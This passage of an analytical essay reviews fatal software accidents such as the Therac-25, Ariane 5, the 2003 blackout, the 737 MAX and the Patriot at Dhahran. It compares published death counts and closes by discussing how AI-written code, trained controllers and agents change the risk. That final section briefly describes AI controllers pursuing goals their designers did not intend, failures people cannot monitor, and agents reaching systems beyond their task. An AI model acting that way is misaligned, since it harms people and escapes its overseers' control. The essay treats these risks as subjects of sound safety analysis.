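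| 2003 blackout | Race condition | Concealed the loss of high-voltage lines | Separate check that the alarms worked | Displays with no new alarms | Over 3 million hours of operation | 1 blackout | 6 named deaths, or about 90 excess deaths in New York City; $4–10 billion in the US |
| 737 MAX | Faulty specification | Commanded the stabiliser | Cross-check with the second sensor; limit on total movement | Many warnings at once; no mention of MCAS in the manuals | 17 months in service | 2 crashes | 346 deaths on board |

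### Conditions that do not fit every case

If a condition is necessary for harm, it should be present in all four cases. This test can rule conditions out, but it can't prove that the remaining ones matter. All four cases are failures, so a practice common to every engineering project would also pass the test.

Software can cause physical harm without a coding error. Ariane's programmers deliberately left a conversion unprotected, and the specification required the shutdown that followed. MCAS also did what its specification required. Both cases fit Leveson's view that flawed requirements cause almost all software-related accidents. The Therac-25 did have several coding errors, and the Ohio alarm system had one in about four million lines of code, according to The Register. The Ohio error, a race condition, looks like an exception to Leveson's view. It could be blamed on the lack of any requirement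 to detect a failed alarm program, but that reasoning would make almost any coding error a requirements error.

A software fault can also cause physical harm without misleading an operator, as it did on Ariane 5, which had no crew. Operators were misled in Ohio, and it mattered. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes paper charts in the control room that kept scrolling after the servers failed, while the pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line. There is no sign that any operator noticed. At Tyler, the Therac-25 operator saw a reading of 6 units after a massive overdose, but Leveson and Turner call the machine's user interface "really a side issue". A clearer message would have appeared only after the first burst of radiation.

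The harm sometimes comes slowly enough for people to intervene. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the loss of their first major line and the cascade. In other cases there was almost no time: the Therac-25 delivered its overdose at Tyler in less than a second, and Ariane 5 broke up about two seconds after its guidance failed.

Three of the cases involved an old component in a new role. Ariane 5 flew a new trajectory, the Therac-25 ran older routines without the hardware protection that had accompanied them, and MCAS made the failure of a familiar sensor much more dangerous. FirstEnergy's alarm software, however, was doing the job GE had built it for.

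Some features appear in only two of the cases. Fleischman and Crawford's *Once Again, We Need to Ask* compares the Therac-25 with the 737 MAX and finds that both manufacturers denied fault after the first accident. Both also relied on implausible numbers. Boeing calculated that one type of MCAS failure would occur about once in 223 trillion flight hours. At the MAX fleet's first-year pace of 118,000 flight hours, that is once in about 1.9 billion years.

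A manufacturer's denial of fault may explain a second accident, though it cannot explain the first. The two manufacturers that denied fault were also the two whose machines hurt people again before a fix. But two cases are weak evidence, and Ariane 5 could not have repeated its accident before a fix, because it did not fly again until engineers had changed the software.

### Conditions that do fit

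In all four cases, a person or a program acted on wrong information about the machine. The Therac-25 turned on its beam when the beam settings did not match the turntable position. Ariane's main computer processed diagnostic data as flight data. FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and assumed the grid was healthy, and MCAS responded to a false sensor reading. Most control failures fit this description, so it is more useful for designing checks than for predicting which system will fail.

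All four systems also had enough physical power to do serious damage. A rocket releases far more energy than a radiotherapy machine, yet flight 501 killed nobody, so a forecaster estimating deaths also needs to know how many people one failure can reach.

Finally, no independent barrier worked when it was needed. In the blackout, MISO's separate tools could have revealed the danger, but they were not working, for unrelated reasons. Counting the barriers in a design can therefore overstate how much protection they give. Barriers may also be less independent than they look. Leveson observed in 2017 that where manufacturers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them.

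The evidence for this condition is better than for the others because the Therac-20 provides something close to a controlled experiment. It shared the Tyler fault but kept its hardware barrier, and the fault only blew fuses. This suggests that a forecaster would learn less from counting software faults than from finding the machines on which nothing else would stop a bad command.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

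A fifth case can be used to check the conditions drawn from the first four. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire at it. Iraq did not exploit the battery's software fault, so the case is a fair test of how such faults do harm, even if one disputes whether an enemy missile strike counts as an accident.

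GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer handled time. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the program used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a "range gate", the area where the missile should appear next. It then filtered out everything outside that area.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), just as one third is in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 binary digits, so it cut the fraction short and lost about 95 billionths of a second on every tick. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

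3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

At 3,750 miles an hour, the typical speed GAO gives for a Scud, a missile travels about 575 metres in that time. GAO puts the range-gate error at 687 metres, which implies a faster missile. Both figures are far above the shift of about 137 metres at which the battery could no longer track a Scud. The gate had shifted that far after roughly 20 hours.

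The slightly slow clock would have mattered little on its own, because the program used the interval between two times, and the errors almost cancel if both times are too short by the same proportion. Over a one-second interval, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres. But an earlier upgrade had introduced a more accurate conversion, and the programmers accidentally left out the call to it at one point in the program. Because of this partial correction, the range-gate calculation mixed accurate times with inaccurate ones, and the full error of a third of a second entered the result.

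On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The battery would lose its target at a 50% shift, which at that rate would take 20 hours, but officials did not calculate this from the data. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

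The case meets some of the conditions already ruled out. It involved a coding error, and the Patriot was in a new role. Its designers had expected it to track aircraft flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The crew also lacked information. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a newsgroup summary of an Aviation Week article, reports that the system did not display the Scud. The fault developed slowly, and people had days in which to clear it.

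Two of the conditions that fit the first four cases apply here unchanged. The program searched for the missile in the wrong place, and no independent mechanism checked the clock or limited how long the battery ran. The condition about physical power needs rewording to include software meant to stop an outside danger, because the destructive force came from the Scud and the Patriot was the barrier against it.

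### Why the barriers were missing

These conditions explain how harm happens, but not why organisations put such machines into service. There are three main explanations for that, and a forecaster would look at different evidence depending on which is right.

Leveson blames the whole system that builds and runs a machine for accidents. In her study of five spacecraft accidents, she argues that most of the components worked as specified but were dangerous in combination. The loss of Mars Polar Lander is an example. Sensors in its legs produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but it was not in the software requirements. The program probably treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

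Leveson also found poor communication and unclear responsibility in most of the accidents. This is weaker evidence, because successful projects may have the same problems. She cites a better comparison by Lutz, who examined 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors tended to have different origins from the others, and came most often from gaps in the written requirements and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

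On this view, a forecaster should look for requirements that cover only normal conditions, warnings that nobody is responsible for following up, and cuts to safety work. For example, the programme office considered the software mature and so halved its support for monitoring software development and testing before a 1999 launch that left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit.

The sociologist Charles Perrow put more weight on the type of technology. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody expects. In a tightly coupled system, a small problem spreads before anyone can understand it. Tight coupling calls for central control, while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot, and an organisation cannot fully provide both. Perrow concluded that some accidents are unavoidable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A forecaster who followed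 his theory would rank technologies by complexity and coupling, and give less weight to how careful each operator seems.

This theory fits the last minutes of the 2003 blackout well, but it is less convincing where people had already identified the danger. Boeing engineers had questioned the single sensor years before the crashes, and the Army had diagnosed the Patriot's drift before the attack.

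Ding (2024) makes the same objection about Dhahran in *Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, and looks for the cause in how armed forces buy and develop software. They often use a "waterfall" process, in which the contractor settles the requirements first and operators try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive.

Ding's examples include the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing. During development, an engineer with combat experience had argued for a display of how fast a target's altitude was changing, but the contractor did not include one, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle.

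The theory fits the 737 MAX reasonably well, because Boeing did not test a false activation with all the warnings it would trigger before airlines flew the aircraft. It does little to explain the Ohio race condition, which users could hardly have found by trying the system earlier.

GAO's account suggests that a better Army organisation could have prevented the deaths at Dhahran, so Ding also goes too far in denying this. A message telling crews to restart the computer at least every 20 hours would probably have been enough, and officials already had the data needed to write it.

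The evidence that a different process is safer is also limited. Ding points to the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where the US Air Force scheduled flights with software built in short cycles with regular user feedback. When the system had trouble handling the number of flights, its developers made several repairs within 12 hours. But this was one 17-day operation, as Ding acknowledges. Frequent changes also carry risks. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation took the system out of action for at least an hour or two.

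A forecaster who accepts Ding's argument would ask when real users first tried a system, which known defects remain, and how long a correction takes to reach every copy. That delay matters whichever theory is right, because every copy keeps the fault until it is corrected. At Dhahran, the new software arrived 15 days after the Army received the Israeli data. Airlines flew the MAX with MCAS unchanged for almost 19 weeks between the Lion Air crash and the second crash.

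## Counting fatal software accidents and their death tolls

The four cases include six fatal accidents: three on the Therac-25, the 2003 blackout and the two 737 MAX crashes. Two of the six killed more than 100 people each. One in three is far too high an estimate for fatal software accidents in general, because these cases are famous partly for being so bad. The same few cases recur in lists of software failures. A table in *Software is infrastructure* (2025), for example, includes the Therac-25, Ariane 5, the Patriot and the 737 MAX.

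Several researchers have tried to count fatal software accidents beyond the famous cases. Their totals differ widely. Calculating a rate would also require the number of uses in which nothing went wrong, such as safe flights or radiotherapy sessions, and nobody has that number for every industry.

### MacKenzie's count to 1992

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie published his count in 1994. He drew on reports of computer failures that Peter Neumann had long collected in *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter for computer scientists, and, from 1985, in an online forum called RISKS. MacKenzie read every issue for deaths that seemed to involve a computer, then looked for an official inquiry or an independent investigation of each. He included a death if the computer was causally important, even if other things had gone wrong. He kept most of the poorly documented cases but labelled them as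 such.

One hard case was the failure of a new computerised dispatch system at the London Ambulance Service in the autumn of 1992. Patients died on the days of the failure, but the coroners seem to have thought that faster ambulances would not have saved them, so MacKenzie left the case out. *Software is infrastructure* puts the death toll of the same failure at 20 to 30.

MacKenzie estimated about 1,100 deaths worldwide to the end of 1992, give or take 1,000. The count was 1,075, plus an unknown number of cancer patients in Staffordshire, England. Staff at a hospital there had always adjusted radiation doses by hand to allow for the distance between the beam's source and the skin. In 1982 the hospital installed planning software that made the same adjustment, but the staff did not realise this and kept making it too. About 1,000 patients received too little radiation before the hospital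 found the mistake in 1991. Clinicians judged that the number of resulting deaths was "in the tens rather than the hundreds".

He sorted the deaths by their main computer-related cause:

- Physical causes, mostly radio interference with electronics, accounted for 48.
- Software error accounted for 30, of whom 28 died at Dhahran and two at Tyler.
- Problems in human-computer interaction accounted for 988, plus the Staffordshire patients.
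- The other nine deaths had too little information to classify.

Software error caused 30 of the 1,075 deaths, or less than 3%, but MacKenzie used the term narrowly. His interaction category includes programs that did what their designers intended and still misled people. In 1992, for example, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain in France, killing 87 people. The investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to choose a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead chose a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The control panel showed both settings as two-digit numbers. If faults in the specification count as software errors, this was probably a software accident. The death toll for the reference class therefore lies somewhere between 30 and 1,075.

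### Three events and three quarters of the deaths

Three accidents, which killed 816 people in all, account for most of the total. In 1979 an airliner on a sightseeing trip crashed in Antarctica, killing 257 people, after nobody told the crew about a change to its navigation system. In 1983 a Korean airliner strayed over Soviet territory, apparently because its autopilot was following the compass instead of the navigation system, and Soviet forces shot it down, killing 269. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

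The table sorts MacKenzie's cases into nested tiers. It leaves out the Staffordshire patients, and its middle tier omits 22 deaths in US military helicopter crashes that he lists only as a group.

| Deaths in the accident | Number of accidents | Deaths | Share of the 1,075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 3 | 816 | 76% |
| At least 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 93% |
| At least 1 | More than 40 | 1,075 | 100% |

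Fewer than one accident in 13 reached the top tier, compared with one in three among the famous cases. Those three accidents account for most of the deaths, but their inclusion in the count is open to challenge. In two of them, the aircraft was misidentified and deliberately shot down. In the accidents in Antarctica and over Soviet territory, the navigation equipment seems to have followed the instructions people gave it. A stricter analyst could remove all three accidents, leaving 259 deaths. MacKenzie could not establish whether deaths were rising or falling over time, because the years of these three accidents had far more deaths than the others.

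### The margin of error

The margin of 1,000 is MacKenzie's judgement, not a statistical interval. Someone who blamed operators for most of the interaction cases, or who did not count a missile strike as an accident, would reach a much lower total. MacKenzie thought that only "bizarre definitions" could bring it much below 100.

MacKenzie was sure his count had missed deaths. Neumann's contributors relied mainly on the English-language press, and suspiciously few cases came from the former Soviet bloc. The largest gap was probably in deaths involving computer-controlled industrial machinery. MacKenzie found only 22, and he had systematic figures only for Britain and France, for limited periods. Such an accident usually kills one worker, on the premises of an employer who may not want publicity.

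He nevertheless doubted that the missing deaths came to much more than 1,000. A larger number would require at least one unrecorded catastrophe with several hundred victims, and Neumann's contributors examined every large air crash for signs of computer trouble. This uneven coverage distorts the severity distribution, because a count that includes nearly every airliner crash but misses many factory deaths overstates the share of large accidents.

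Neumann (2015) says in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* that he knows of further cases that never became public, and he marks a few of the published ones as possibly bogus.

### Why the total was so low

Even 2,000 deaths would be few compared with the 4,274 on British roads in 1992 alone. MacKenzie found the low toll puzzling, because software is full of errors and rarely works well when first put to real use. He thought the toll was low because engineers distrusted computers. They hesitated to give computers control of anything dangerous, and when they did, they added hardware interlocks, backup systems and containment.

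He called this a self-negating prophecy. Computers had a good safety record partly because designers expected them to fail, and if designers came to trust that record, they might remove the protection that had helped produce it. He had no comparison group to test the idea, but the Therac machines fit it well. AECL trusted its software enough to leave out the Therac-20's protective circuits, and the same coding error then began to kill people. Because the low total comes from computers used with other safeguards, it is a poor guide to how many deaths they would cause without them.

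### Thirty years of "glitches"

Twenty years later, for *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) searched three large news archives for eight words that reporters use for software trouble. "Bug" usually meant an insect or an illness, and "fault" often turned up in political stories. Only "glitch" referred to software more often than not. It appeared in 386,381 articles between January 1980 and July 2012.

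A program grouped the articles into 58,577 stories by comparing their wording and dates. The researchers then read a sample of 6,705 stories, which took about 1,000 hours, and found that 3,977 were about software. Of those, 47 reported at least one death due partly to a software problem. About a third of these involved collisions of aircraft or cars. Others were harder to foresee. In 2010 a nurse, misled by a hospital's faulty bar-code system, gave a woman in labour an epidural painkiller through a vein instead of penicillin. The baby survived but the mother died.

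Three of the 47 stories gave no death toll. In the other 44, the toll ranged from 1 to 270, with a median of 8 and a total of at least 1,691. The mean is almost five times the median:

1,691 ÷ 44 ≈ 38

In MacKenzie's data, a few accidents account for most of the deaths, which is why the mean of 38 is so far above the median of 8. The 22 smaller accidents can have killed at most 22 × 8 = 176 people, so the 22 larger ones must have killed at least 1,515, or about 90% of the total. The mean is therefore a poor forecast for a single accident, since most kill far fewer people and a handful kill far more.

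### The estimate of 15,000 deaths

Ko and colleagues then scaled up. They estimated that about 35,000 of all their stories concerned software, and assumed that the unread ones resembled those they had read:

47 ÷ 3,977 × 35,000 ≈ 414 fatal stories

1,691 ÷ 3,977 × 35,000 ≈ 14,900 deaths

They rounded these to 400 stories, or about one a month, and 15,000 deaths.

The search word could have made both figures too low. In one archive, about 30,000 articles about software used "glitch", while up to 49,000 used one of the seven rejected words. Many of the latter were about the year-2000 date problem, which hurt few people. But reporters may avoid "glitch" when writing about a fatal crash because the word sounds too light. Restricting the search to English had a similar effect. 77% of the fatal stories came from North America, which has only a small share of the world's population.

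The sampling method pushes the estimate of deaths the other way, making it too high. The researchers concentrated on stories with six or more articles and added a random selection of the rest, so they read 11% of the stories but 34% of the articles. A crash that kills 270 people will almost always get more than five articles, so most of the largest disasters in the archive should already have been in the sample. Multiplying the sample's deaths by nearly nine therefore adds deaths from large disasters that were never reported.

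This objection applies less to the number of fatal stories, because heavy coverage did not generally go with deaths. Only one of the 100 most-covered stories reported any deaths, while 66 reported delays, for example to voting, flights or share trading. If the figure of 400 fatal stories is right, but the accidents in the roughly 350 unread ones killed the median of 8 people each, they would add 2,800 deaths to the 1,691, for a total of about 4,500. Even this may be too high, because an accident that gets little coverage has probably killed fewer people than the median.

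The program also linked articles only if a similar one had appeared within the previous week, so it could count a crash and the official report on it a year later as two stories with the same victims. The researchers also had to accept the reporters' view of the cause. They mention a *Los Angeles Times* figure of 102 deaths from sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, which combines the software-related brake fault with "other problems". The researchers call news an unreliable guide to how often software problems occur.

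### Newer counts

In *Software-Related Fatal Failures*, Sycofyllos and Enoiu (2021) repeated MacKenzie's exercise with later issues of the same newsletter. They found 73 fatal cases between 1978 and 2014 in which software was a crucial contributing factor. They graded the evidence for each as good, poor or controversial, and warn that the collection is incomplete.

The largest recent survey, *FAIL* (2024), used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model to read news from 11 outlets. It identified 2,457 software failures between 2010 and 2022. People died in about 123 of them, or 5%, compared with 1.2% of the failures in the survey by Ko and colleagues. *FAIL* concludes that software failures have become more severe.

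That conclusion is weak because the two surveys measured different things. *FAIL* searched for words such as "hack" and "crash" as well as "bug", and about half of its failures would not count as accidents because they involved someone who meant to do harm. The share of failures with no consequence fell from 50% to 5% between the surveys, which probably reflects how the two teams classified failures more than any change in software. In tests, Ko's team agreed perfectly on which stories reported deaths, while two people classifying consequences for *FAIL* agreed 65% of the time. *FAIL*'s model also merged separate accidents, counting the two 737 MAX crashes as one incident.

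The counts also imply very different frequencies:

| Count | Period | Fatal accidents or stories | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie | About 1978–1992 | More than 40 | About 3 |
| Sycofyllos and Enoiu | 1978–2014 | 73 | 2 |
| Ko and colleagues, stories read | 1980–2012 | 47 | 1.4 |
| Ko and colleagues, scaled up | 1980–2012 | About 400 | 12 |
| *FAIL* | 2010–2022 | About 123 | 9 |

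The low figures come from cases that someone examined individually, and they omit any that the newsletter or the sample missed. The high figures come from scaling up or from automatic classification. The English-language press probably reports between two and twelve fatal accidents a year in which software plays a part. This range excludes accidents that the press never reported.

### Disputed tolls and shares of blame

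Sources that agree an accident belongs in the count can still disagree about how many people it killed. The trade magazine Baseline's list of software-linked deaths includes three from the 2003 blackout, but New York City's health department identified six and a statistical study estimated 90. The same list includes five deaths from the radiation overdoses in Panama, where at least 18 patients eventually died of the effects. A count made soon after an accident will often be too low, because some victims die years later.

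Deaths are harder to count when software is only partly to blame. In 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people, and a jury later held the maker of its flight-management system 17% responsible. A researcher can count all 159 deaths, none of them, or 17% (27 deaths). Researchers usually count the full toll once software's role passes some threshold of importance. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but one judgement about one crash can change a total by more than a hundred deaths.

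### The case that software kills almost nobody

Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, doubts that there are deaths to count. He searched Britain's accident statistics and found none directly attributed to software. He also read the 44 US aviation accident reports from January 2000 to August 2005 that contained the word "software", and concluded that software had caused none of the accidents. He calls this the profession's "dead bodies problem". In *The 520'th post*, published in late November 2018, he wrote that nobody in the previous ten years had attributed an accident with 100 or more deaths to software faults.

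Lion Air flight 610 had crashed a month earlier with 189 people aboard. Investigators had not yet established the cause, so Jones's statement may have been accurate when he made it, but it shows how quickly a clean record can end. The count also depends heavily on what "attributed" means. Jones looked for accidents whose root cause was software, and investigators seldom name a single root cause. MacKenzie included deaths in which a computer had played a part, and so found hundreds where Jones's test would find almost none.

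Jones accepts that deaths might be hidden "in ones and twos within other causes", or that investigators might be unable to prove a software fault they cannot reproduce. Software errors usually leave no physical trace, unlike broken parts, which often survive a crash. In *A Fire Code for Software?* (2018), a discussion among safety engineers, one participant replied to Jones that he was certain the deaths had occurred but less sure that anyone had attributed them to software.

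Hospitals are a likely place for such deaths. A 2018 Gresham College lecture cites an estimate that preventable errors and accidents contribute to 440,000 deaths a year in US hospitals. If the true figure were a tenth of that, and software played a part in one of every 1,000 of those deaths, there would still be 44 such deaths a year, and in 25 years they would exceed MacKenzie's worldwide total. Nobody has measured software's share, so this example shows only how many deaths could go unnoticed.

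Data is scarce even in industries that investigate accidents well. In a 2024 NASA presentation, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop notes that very little literature describes how software fails in aircraft and spacecraft. MacKenzie traced the problem to regulation. Each industry's regulator usually predates the computer and keeps its own records, so nobody combines what the regulators learn about software.

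### What medical recalls add

Data on medical device recalls come from a regulator's files, so they don't depend on press coverage. The FDA studied 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998 and traced 242 (7.7%) to faulty software. In 192 of those 242, almost 80%, someone had introduced the defect while changing software already in use. The National Research Council, which reports the study, thinks the true number of software failures was probably much higher because hospitals reported so few device problems.

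In 80% of the recalled devices, a later change introduced a defect that the original program did not have. Years of safe operation before such a change are weak evidence that the software is safe after it. The Therac-25 was different, because its faults were present from the start and caused failures only under certain conditions.

Recalls can give only a rough idea of how many deaths the published totals miss, because they count defective products rather than injured patients. The FDA's main database of device problems recorded almost 30,000 deaths from device failures between 1985 and 2005. If software caused the same share of those deaths as it did of recalls, it killed about 2,300 people in one industry in 20 years, mostly one or two at a time. That would be more than MacKenzie found in all industries worldwide. The assumption is a guess, since a fault that leads to a recall may be more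 or less deadly than average. But the result suggests that the published totals could be wrong mainly because they miss small accidents.

Small accidents can also share a cause. Between 1990 and 2000, software problems led to recalls of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. A severity distribution that treats each patient's death as a separate accident would hide a flaw the devices shared.

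### The missing catastrophe

None of these counts includes a software accident that killed thousands. The National Research Council saw the greatest potential for one in nuclear power stations, chemical works and stores of liquefied gas, nearly all of which use software for monitoring and control. It cited a US government finding that 123 chemical plants could each expose more than a million people to a toxic release. One Tennessee plant's own worst-case estimate was that a cloud of sulphur dioxide would threaten 60,000 people with death or serious injury. These figures show how many people live within reach of a release if every safeguard fails, but not how likely that is.

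The record only loosely limits the chance that a fatal software accident kills more than 270 people. None of the 44 accidents with known tolls in the news survey did. If 1 in 15 fatal software accidents killed that many, a random sample of 44 would still include none with probability (14/15)^44, or about 5%, so the sample alone cannot confidently rule out a share slightly below 1 in 15. Including unrecorded accidents in the count would tighten the limit, because a disaster with thousands of victims would be hard to miss even where single deaths go unrecorded. If there were really 400 fatal accidents and none was that large, the same reasoning would put the share of such disasters below 1%.

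Even a share that small would matter for the total death toll. If a fatal accident happened every month and 1 in 400 was such a disaster, one would occur about every 33 years. If it killed 2,000 people, it would cause more deaths than Ko and colleagues found in three decades of news.

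## Adjusting the record for what AI changes

People wrote almost all the software in these accidents line by line. AI can write the code for the same machines, control the process itself, or work on live systems as an agent. The record of these accidents is a good guide to AI-written code, a weaker guide to AI controllers and a poor guide to agents.

### AI-written code

A program written by a language model can contain the same kinds of fault as any other software, and the same interlocks can stop it. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that even the largest models often made simple mistakes. But all of these programs had failed to compile or had gone wrong when run. Engineers tend to find such errors early, so the study provides little evidence about latent faults.

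A bigger change is that many companies may soon get their code from the same few models. Suppose that 100 power stations each have a 1% chance of a dangerous fault in their software. On average, one station will have a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more stations have one is less than 1 in a million. If every station has the same fault or none, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 have it.

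Engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority result. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

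Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision.

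*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The students' programs had more shared failures, but the published figures imply that 16 of the 48 AI programs, which together covered all three languages, failed on the same 419 tests. The programs had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, and the usual mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

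Voting still reduced failures. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs, though one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program average.

### Whether better models share fewer errors

A company could try to reduce shared faults by using different models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. Latent faults often cause failures only on such inputs,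 as Ariane 5's did.

The evidence conflicts on whether this will improve as models do. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample failed in more distinctive ways, but they did not test the largest models available. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, most of them answering multiple-choice questions, and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

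Two newer studies also suggest that the best models make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and one with openly available weights. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems, and every model failed on 17 of them. On coding tasks, every model tested failed on the same 7.9%. Voting among models cannot correct an error they all make. Some of this overlap may come from faulty questions, since correct answers are marked wrong when the official answer is wrong.

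The adjustment for shared faults therefore raises the expected size of the worst accidents more clearly than their number. It should not be too large, because many companies already run the same conventional software. GE, for example, had to send its 2003 alarm patch to more than 100 utilities.

### One fault on millions of machines

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Its software expected 20 values and tried to read a 21st, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The fault was latent, and the company had no test for the case that triggered it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows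 sensors were back online, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 US hospitals, affecting nearly 1,100 services. Of those services, 58.5% were nonclinical or could not be classified. The researchers monitored whether hospital systems responded over the internet, so their results cannot show whether the outage injured any patients.

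The update did little direct physical damage because a crashed office computer does not move anything. Still, even one death per million of the 8.5 million crashes would have meant eight or nine deaths. As in the 2003 blackout, each of those deaths might have looked ordinary.

The number of copies matters only in combination with what each copy can do. In *AI Accidents*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a more dangerous update that teaches a taxi company's driverless cars to brake when they detect a face near the windscreen. When the cars meet buses carrying a singer's portrait, they brake suddenly and cause thousands of collisions.

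Companies can limit this risk by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. AI increases the number of machines a fault could reach, but the number it does reach also depends on how long the company waits between stages.

### AI controllers without a specification

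Arnold and Toner divide AI failures into three types. In a *robustness failure*, unusual input makes the system malfunction. In a *specification failure*, the system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted. In an *assurance failure*, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

Conventional software has failed in all of these ways. A false sensor reading set off MCAS, Ariane 5's requirements left out its trajectory, and FirstEnergy's operators could not tell that their alarms had stopped. The types are therefore a useful checklist, but they do not distinguish AI accidents from older ones.

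The main difference is that a trained controller has no complete written specification. Engineers give it examples or a score to maximise, and it learns its own way of responding. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented cases, a utility uses AI to run its power stations for profit during a heatwave. The software keeps changing the turbines' output to exploit small price differences. Nobody has set it up to account for the wear this causes, so dozens of turbines fail.

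The lack of a specification also makes repairs harder. After the second Yakima accident, engineers could find the variable that rolled over and correct how the program set it. A trained model has no equivalent line to correct, so engineers have to retrain it or restrict what it can do, then check that they have not made something else worse.

Testing gives limited reassurance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams, 2021) describes image-recognition systems that do well in tests but misidentify a picture after someone changes a single pixel. Systems trained with random disturbances can also have rare, catastrophic failures that never appear during training. Deliberately searching for the worst disturbances exposes more of these failures, but cannot cover every possible input.

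Arnold and Toner contrast this with older automated systems, which they say engineers often checked by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis. They overstate the contrast for life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of even conventional life-critical software. Engineers running 1,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see a failure that happens once in a billion hours. The estimated frequency of failures should be adjusted upward for trained controllers, but the record of conventional software already includes dangerous faults that testing missed.

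The lessons about hardware barriers from past control-software failures apply to AI almost unchanged. The Therac-20's protective circuits would have stopped an unsafe beam whether the command came from a programmer's code or a neural network.

### AI agents on live systems

A conventional controller can use only the connections its designers gave it, so engineers can list the wrong commands it might send. An agent with access to a company's network may find systems and combine commands that nobody considered, so a comparable past accident is much harder to find.

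Physical limits still apply. Williams wrote in 2021 that AI could do harm only through the power people put directly in its control. That is less reassuring when the AI is an agent, because one password can give it access to many systems. A forecaster has to consider everything the agent can reach, including equipment unrelated to its task.

Agents also leave people less time to react. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between losing their first major line and the cascade. An agent that changed one setting a second could make 3,600 changes in that time. Speed can also help, since an AI monitor might have detected within minutes that FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped. Agents could prevent some accidents and cause others, but they could also act in unforeseen ways, which justifies considering a wider range of outcomes than the old record suggests.

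### Certification as a brake

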